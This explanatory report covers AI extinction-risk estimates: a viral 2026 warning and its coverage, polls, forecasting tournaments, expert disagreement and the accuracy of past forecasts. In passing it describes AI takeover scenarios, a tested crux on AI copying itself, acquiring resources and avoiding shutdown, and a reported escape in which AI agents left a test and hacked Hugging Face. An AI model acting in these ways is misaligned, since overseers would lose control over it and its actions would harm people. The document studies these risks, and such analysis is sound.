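Earlier warnings had reached much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg describes Coxon's audience as more than 100 million accounts, but the number of accounts may be lower because one account can view a post several times.

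Lichtenberg's main explanation is that many Americans had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, so they were more ready to distrust AI companies. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge whether Coxon was right from the size of his audience.

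### How ten years became four

Coxon and Hubinger had made different claims. Coxon described what people in the industry believed could happen by the end of the decade, without saying how likely they thought it was. Hubinger gave his own probability, for a period ending in 2036. But his post quoted Coxon's and began with "Jacob is correct here", so readers could easily treat the two as one forecast.

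Ali kept Hubinger's deadline, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* said Hubinger had reaffirmed Coxon's point about the end of the decade. A week later, Shendruk combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline of 2030.

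The change more than doubles the implied risk per year. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the risk varies from year to year, but he doesn't say in his post how much of it comes before 2031.

PBS softened what Coxon said, reporting that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life". Zeteo overstated Wolfe's view by billing him as one of nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "Very Soon", although he gave no date and said he didn't know how likely extinction was.

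Paul Christiano's statement changed in a similar way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment. He wrote that most people could then die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The headline's "human extinction" is narrower than Christiano's concern, since he estimated in 2023 that an AI takeover would have only a 50% chance of killing most people.

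### The case for speaking publicly

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If that is right, publishing their estimates tells the public what people in the industry already tell each other. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, confirmed in his own thread that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

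Later in September, the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research released video statements by current and former employees of AI companies to reach the public directly, beyond social media. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more in one video and called that "ridiculously high". The report gives no time frame for his estimate, so he and Hubinger may not be forecasting the same thing. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct".

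Many people suspected another motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and Axios reports that some saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Others took it as a threat, including Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Coxon had an unusually good answer to the suspicion of a financial motive, because he had left two months before any of his equity vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Thomas, who had not had to give up his equity, wrote that he would do so for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving.

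Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief. Axios also points out that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, while the public hears the kind of safety warning nobody would accept from an aircraft manufacturer.

### Two objections to the numbers

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) asks what purpose estimates of the probability of AI doom serve. He starts from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which forecasts need a measurable outcome and a deadline so that people can check them, whereas nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction if it came true. People make predictions to make better decisions, but also as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. Harford sees some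 promise in the AI Risks Outlook because it also covers smaller disasters, which people can observe.

He also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. His example is a maker of mainframe computers that forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners might have got the total right and still failed to see that much of the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was 10% still wouldn't know whether to worry most about engineered viruses or about AI that resists being shut down.

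Harford questions whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. The September posts did start some. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. But Coxon's first post, the one most people saw, contained no number, so the episode doesn't show that a p(doom) estimate was needed to start those conversations.

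Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that a better method would not help, because there are no data to put into it, and that an average of many hunches is only another hunch. People trust the figure because of the speaker's reputation. She draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's critique and adds that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing and from those who profit from it. The AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,600 incidents. In one of her examples, scammers used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

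Her mistake about the deadline doesn't weaken these arguments. But today's scams are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of AI later. Her point about attention is stronger, though it would apply equally to a warning without a percentage.

### A mathematician decides to look into it

Timothy Gowers's October essay shows how someone outside AI safety can come to take the question seriously without being prompted by viral posts. Just after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced over the summer that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In early September he founded an institute to involve other mathematicians in the field and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

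Until then climate change had worried him more. He admits he had avoided the subject because he feared it would impose moral responsibilities on him. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could face his young grandson without trying hard to reduce it. He had also relied on what he now regards as first-layer arguments, the objections people think of before they have read the standard replies. One was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

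The September posts affected what he wrote. Extinction risk became a hot topic while he was still drafting, and he eventually started again. By then another mathematician had given him Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he read within a day. He doesn't try to persuade readers of a particular position, but hopes that those who dismiss the risk will at least look for answers to the usual replies to their objections. A colleague's career change, an invitation and the book seem to have done more to change his mind than anyone's estimate of the probability of doom.

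### Did public opinion change?

Ten days after Coxon resigned, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll. A Yahoo/YouGov poll had already found in October 2025 that 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026), so the fear was less recent than the "now" in Landymore's title suggests. Two later polls asked about similar fears in different words, one before the posts (reported in Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026) and one after them (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

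| Date | What the poll measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Adults who thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
| May 29–June 3, 2026 | Registered voters who thought human extinction because of AI was likely | 27% |
| Published September 30, 2026 | Adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The differences between these polls don't show that opinion changed, because the polls asked different questions and one included only registered voters. Comparing the last two rows directly would suggest that fear of extinction nearly tripled after the posts, and the same method would suggest that it halved between October and June. We would expect a higher figure in the last row even if nobody had changed their mind, because a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be very concerned about it.

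Repeating a poll question makes it easier to judge how opinion changes. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 (YouGov (2023)) and 43% that November (YouGov (2023)). By late 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported in September 2026 that concern had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

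The change among liberals is large, but it happened at some point over three years. In July 2026 alone, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Other measures of concern were also rising before Coxon resigned. Semafor reported that, in polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken from September 18 to 21, is as consistent with that longer trend as with a reaction to the posts.

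Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, a shorter period that included the episode. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. The question isn't about extinction, so fear of extinction could have grown without affecting the answers. But these results provide no evidence that the posts turned people against AI in general.

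It would be useful to repeat Jain's poll, which was taken before the posts. In it, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put AI in their top two.

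## Why estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from almost 0% to almost 100%. This is partly because people are answering different questions and partly because they really disagree. Several organised attempts have not resolved the disagreement.

### How one set of beliefs gives five answers

Farah, an invented forecaster, thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100. If somebody does, she sees a 25% chance that AI takes over. If AI takes over, she sees a 40% chance that it kills everyone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that any takeover or extinction would come soon after AGI, and that AI can't wipe out humanity without first taking over.

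| What someone asks Farah | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2036? | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 | 4% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 | 8% |
| Will AI take over by 2036? | 0.4 × 0.25 | 10% |
| If somebody builds AGI, will it cause human extinction? | 0.25 × 0.4 | 10% |
| Will AI take over by 2100? | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% |
| If somebody builds AGI, will it take over? | 0.25 | 25% |

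Someone compiling a list could report any of these figures as her p(doom), though the highest is six times the lowest. The two 10% answers match only by coincidence. If she became twice as confident that AGI will arrive by 2036, her probability of a takeover by 2036 would rise to 20%, but her probability of extinction if somebody builds AGI would stay at 10%.

Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. Suppose George and Farah both give a 10% chance of doom by 2036, but George means extinction and Farah means a takeover. If Farah puts the chance of extinction by then at 4%, she and George disagree about extinction even though they give the same number.

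### Three published figures

Real estimates differ in the same ways. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer again after seeing a summary of the group's answers. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, answered questions about catastrophe in Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, published estimates of AI risk in 2022.

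| Who answered | What has to happen | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's experts | A catastrophic outcome from one kind of AI risk | Five years | Current trends continue | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| LEAP's experts | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 10% |
| Samotsvety | AI causes an existential catastrophe | None | Somebody develops AGI by 2070 | 38% |

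A headline could summarize either of the first two rows as "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe", but the rows use different definitions of catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. In MIT's survey, according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A cyberattack could therefore meet MIT's definition through financial losses alone, without killing anyone.

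Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only five of the 24 kinds of risk stayed above 10% when MIT's experts assumed that people would take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

People can also give very different answers to the same question when they have to express them in a different format. This can shift researchers' forecasts of human-level AI by 17 years, and it can affect small probabilities far more. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described an example in a podcast by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

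The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. The researchers then gave the same group examples of known small probabilities, such as the roughly 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million.

The first answer, 2%, is 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million, although nobody had given the public any new information about AI. With a world population of eight billion, the first means 160 million expected deaths and the second fewer than 300.

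Either figure may misstate the public's real opinion. People who are used to percentages may choose 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely", because smaller numbers rarely come up in daily life. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. But the examples may have pulled people's answers too low. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list.

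Examples can improve an estimate. During the podcast, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can find out which way of asking about bee stings works best by checking the answers against records, but the same way of asking may not work best for extinction.

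The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested separating the two effects by giving some people the same rare examples as percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled opinions, and on superforecasters, who use probabilities all the time. That seems reasonable, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 600.

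### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out how much people disagree when they answer the same question. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them.

Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for good written explanations. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported these final medians for AI:

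| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the tournament, extinction meant a population below 5,000. The experts' estimate of its probability by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030, the experts' estimate was 200 times as high (0.02% compared with 0.0001%), though hardly anyone has practice in distinguishing probabilities that small.

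The superforecasters' doubts about AGI explain only part of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. Some participants doubted that AI could reach the millions of people in remote places, or would have much reason to try. Others replied that AI might use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has invented yet.

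Despite this gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks.

### Why the discussion changed so little

Between the first private forecasts and the final ones, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the groups shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger gave little weight to even this movement, because the news may have affected the forecasts as much as the discussion did.

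He described unproductive exchanges in which one participant would cite a philosopher's estimate of the risk and a superforecaster would reply that a single philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. Discussion took place in comment threads among mostly anonymous teammates, and one person often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the question. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

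The experts were also unusual in that about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about such risks are probably more willing to spend months forecasting them, so the experts' 3% estimate may be higher than a typical AI expert's.

People with less settled opinions can change their minds much faster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates the most. Both figures are high partly because "unimpeded" rules out any chance that society restrains AI.

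Forecasters who did better on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is a hint about who might be right, since the paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand those opponents' arguments best.

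A simpler explanation is that most people expect others to think somewhat as they do, so someone whose own estimate is 32% will overestimate everyone else's and score badly, even if 32% is right. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. In a later check of the tournament's near-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the short-term record does not clearly favour the lower estimates either.

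### Skilled forecasters with a much higher estimate

Forecasters with good records do not always give a low p(doom). The forecasting group Samotsvety chose most of its members for their accuracy on forecasting sites, and a few are also superforecasters. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, 11 members put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before such AI.

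Different definitions explain only part of the gap between Samotsvety's estimate and the superforecasters'. Samotsvety's 25% for an AI takeover is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but a takeover might leave people alive. If Samotsvety shared Farah's 40% chance that a takeover kills everyone, its figure for extinction would be 10%, still 26 times the superforecasters'.

Samotsvety's members had spent several weekly meetings going through Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and about five of them had some expertise in AI. The group may have given a higher figure because its members understood the arguments better, or because it attracts people who find them convincing. Some members had joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. The five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before gave a combined 14%, which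 is lower than the whole group's figure but still far above the tournament's.

The individual answers behind the group's 25% also varied widely, from 3% to 91.5%. To combine them, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

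The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule would not count if people lived comfortably under it.

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group still thought a catastrophe was about 170 times as likely as the sceptics did. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three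 of them because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The study's strict definition explains some of the gap. When the researchers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. That is still a 32-fold difference, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

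The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. That choice does make the study a hard test of whether discussion can bring the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that poor understanding was probably not the main problem, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. But in the forum discussion of the results, one reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out an important point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group had put this point first in its own summary.

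### What evidence by 2030 could settle

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250. The question that would bring the groups' estimates closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

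Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each crux would narrow the gap on average, weighting each possible answer by how likely it was. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer to the METR question would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The sceptics' figures help explain why the effect is so small. Karger recalled that they saw only about a 1% chance that METR would find such abilities. If it did, they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, still far below 20%. If METR found nothing, they would hardly change their estimate, because they had expected that result. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

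The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about whether alignment research was working, while the sceptics watched for signs that AI would seek power or help develop lethal technologies. AI's economic effects in the next few years, a common subject of argument, were not a strong crux.

Longer-run expectations explained more of the disagreement. The two groups gave similar median probabilities that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100: 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they gave very different dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Several sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that people would remain necessary for many unusual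 tasks.

The groups almost agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time. This question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so the longer period can't explain all of the agreement. Still, many of the sceptics expected AI to become dangerous eventually, and one said that even a 1% risk was high.

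### Who has to prove their case

The two groups also started from different assumptions, each based on a different part of history. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that no machine has ever come close to wiping out humanity. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents.

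This choice determines who has to argue for an exception. A sceptic can start from a very low probability and wait for a convincing case for raising it. One reader of the results suggested that this may be why the concerned group relied more on arguments with several steps. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, however good the excuse for using them, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is strong evidence against such an argument.

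The concerned participants could reverse this argument, as Nate Soares did with Carlsmith's premises. If humanity survives only when many things go right, the optimists have more claims to defend. The two sides have no agreed reference class, so neither starts from a neutral position.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds a similar split over whether AI will transform society at all, and traces it more to beliefs about history than to technical knowledge. People who expect a transformation tend to assume that past acceleration will continue, while sceptics expect particular technologies to level off. Fisher and Severini think the first view needs more argument to support it, particularly in its strong form, which treats the transformation as inevitable. Giving it only a 20% chance requires much less argument.

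### How much depends on what AI can do

LEAP's Wave 9 measured how far people's estimates depend on their expectations for AI. The institute asked panelists for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, in two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

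| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose Hana and Ivan both accept the figures for 2100, and ignore the possibility of moderate progress. Hana thinks there is a 90% chance that progress will be slow, so her overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. Ivan thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be rapid, so his estimate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.2%. His p(doom) is more than three times hers because they expect different rates of progress over the next few years, even though they agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

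But anyone who accepts both conditional figures will end up between 2% and 10%, so differences as large as those in the adversarial collaboration must come partly from beliefs about what happens after capable AI exists. LEAP's forecasters wrote that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

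Wave 9 also asked for the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The usual order of the groups was reversed, with the median superforecaster at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore don't reflect a general confidence that AI is safe.

A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute separated these two kinds of disagreement. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% when both groups assumed that AI would first outperform people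 at month-long, open-ended research projects, so most of the gap disappeared.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about what would happen next. For four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

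With so few participants, one or two people could have changed a median considerably. But the result is consistent with those of the larger projects, in which forecasters came closer on AI's abilities than on its consequences.

### Whether the optimists just know less

Estimates may also differ because some experts know less about AI safety than others. In Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the least worried AI experts also knew the least about AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the two camps Field found, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't.

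Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will ask who might misuse it or what might break, while someone who thinks of it as an agent will ask what goals it would pursue and whether it would let people switch it off. An expert could build excellent AI systems for years without needing to consider the questions about agents, so ignorance of the safety arguments may well explain some low estimates.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments about AI risk can't explain all the differences between estimates. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned specialists, and most still put the probability of AI doom well under 1%.

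### Explanations from motive

Each side also suspects the other of having reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as commercial interest. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen divided people who warn about AI into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists". He put company heads in the second group because regulation could protect their firms from new competitors.

Some companies may benefit in this way, but financial interests can also favor playing down the risk. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, dismisses the warnings. Hinton left Google the same month he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic. None of the forecasting studies compares people who have a financial stake with similar people who don't. Company profits are also unlikely to explain the gap between Samotsvety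 and the tournament's superforecasters, since both groups were chosen mainly for forecasting skill.

There is better evidence that people want to protect their beliefs or their standing. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tournament's participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions where no result would soon embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

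We would expect this pattern if people make bolder forecasts when nobody can check them, but also if they sincerely believe that AI will be fairly safe until it becomes much more capable. The sceptics had the same freedom, since nobody can soon prove a forecast of 0.1% wrong either. One reader of the adversarial collaboration thought the worried side had more to lose by changing its mind, because people who work on AI safety may believe their work is among the most important in history.

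For both groups in that project, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This may partly be because people want to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take it as a sign of new evidence if someone they trust changed their mind, which is a reasonable form of deference.

Fear is the hardest motive to test. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ in mood more than in technical opinion, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". The tournament gives this idea some support, since people who rated the risk from AI highly tended to do the same for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which have little to do with how AI works. A reader of the announcement predicted that personality tests would show the worried participants to be more anxious and more open to unusual ideas, but the institute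 has not reported any such tests.

Karger suggests another explanation for this pattern, that people may disagree about how fragile the world is and how well governments respond to danger. Someone who has watched governments handle a pandemic badly might raise their estimates for all three risks without being an anxious person.

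## How accurate past forecasts have been

Of the AI forecasts that had come due by late 2026, most of those from surveys had underestimated progress, while most bold public predictions with short deadlines had overestimated it. Nearly all of these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do, and very few were about harm.

### How to score a probability

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

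Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

| Forecaster | Probability | Calculation | Brier score |
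|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² | 0.95 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² | 0.84 |
| Someone who says 50% to everything | 50% | (0.5 − 1)² | 0.25 |

Both groups did far worse than a coin toss, but a single question is little evidence of forecasting skill. Even if a forecaster's 2.3% estimates are perfectly accurate, about one in 43 of those events will happen. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions.

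Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but a worse 0.30 if they say 100%.

An average score also depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so the only fair test is to compare people who answered the same questions. Many AI forecasts predict a quantity, such as a test score, instead of a yes-or-no event, and for these reviewers usually just compare the median forecast with the result.

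### The 2022 tournament three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked 38 of the tournament's questions, all of which had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters", according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Language models scored much higher than the forecasters had expected on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

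Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, had suggested a possible reason. People who practise on short-range questions learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect, which helps them forecast the next few months but may mislead them when they forecast several years ahead. The tournament's results fit that explanation, although the experts had less of this practice and still underestimated progress.

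### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of the respondents through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. This group was probably more likely than others to overestimate AI.

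| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
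| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The FrontierMath result is less impressive because some people answered the survey after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

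The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI infers two mistakes from the reasons a few dozen forecasters gave. Some didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their AI was good at cyberattacks.

Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure they saw was several months old. Many also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

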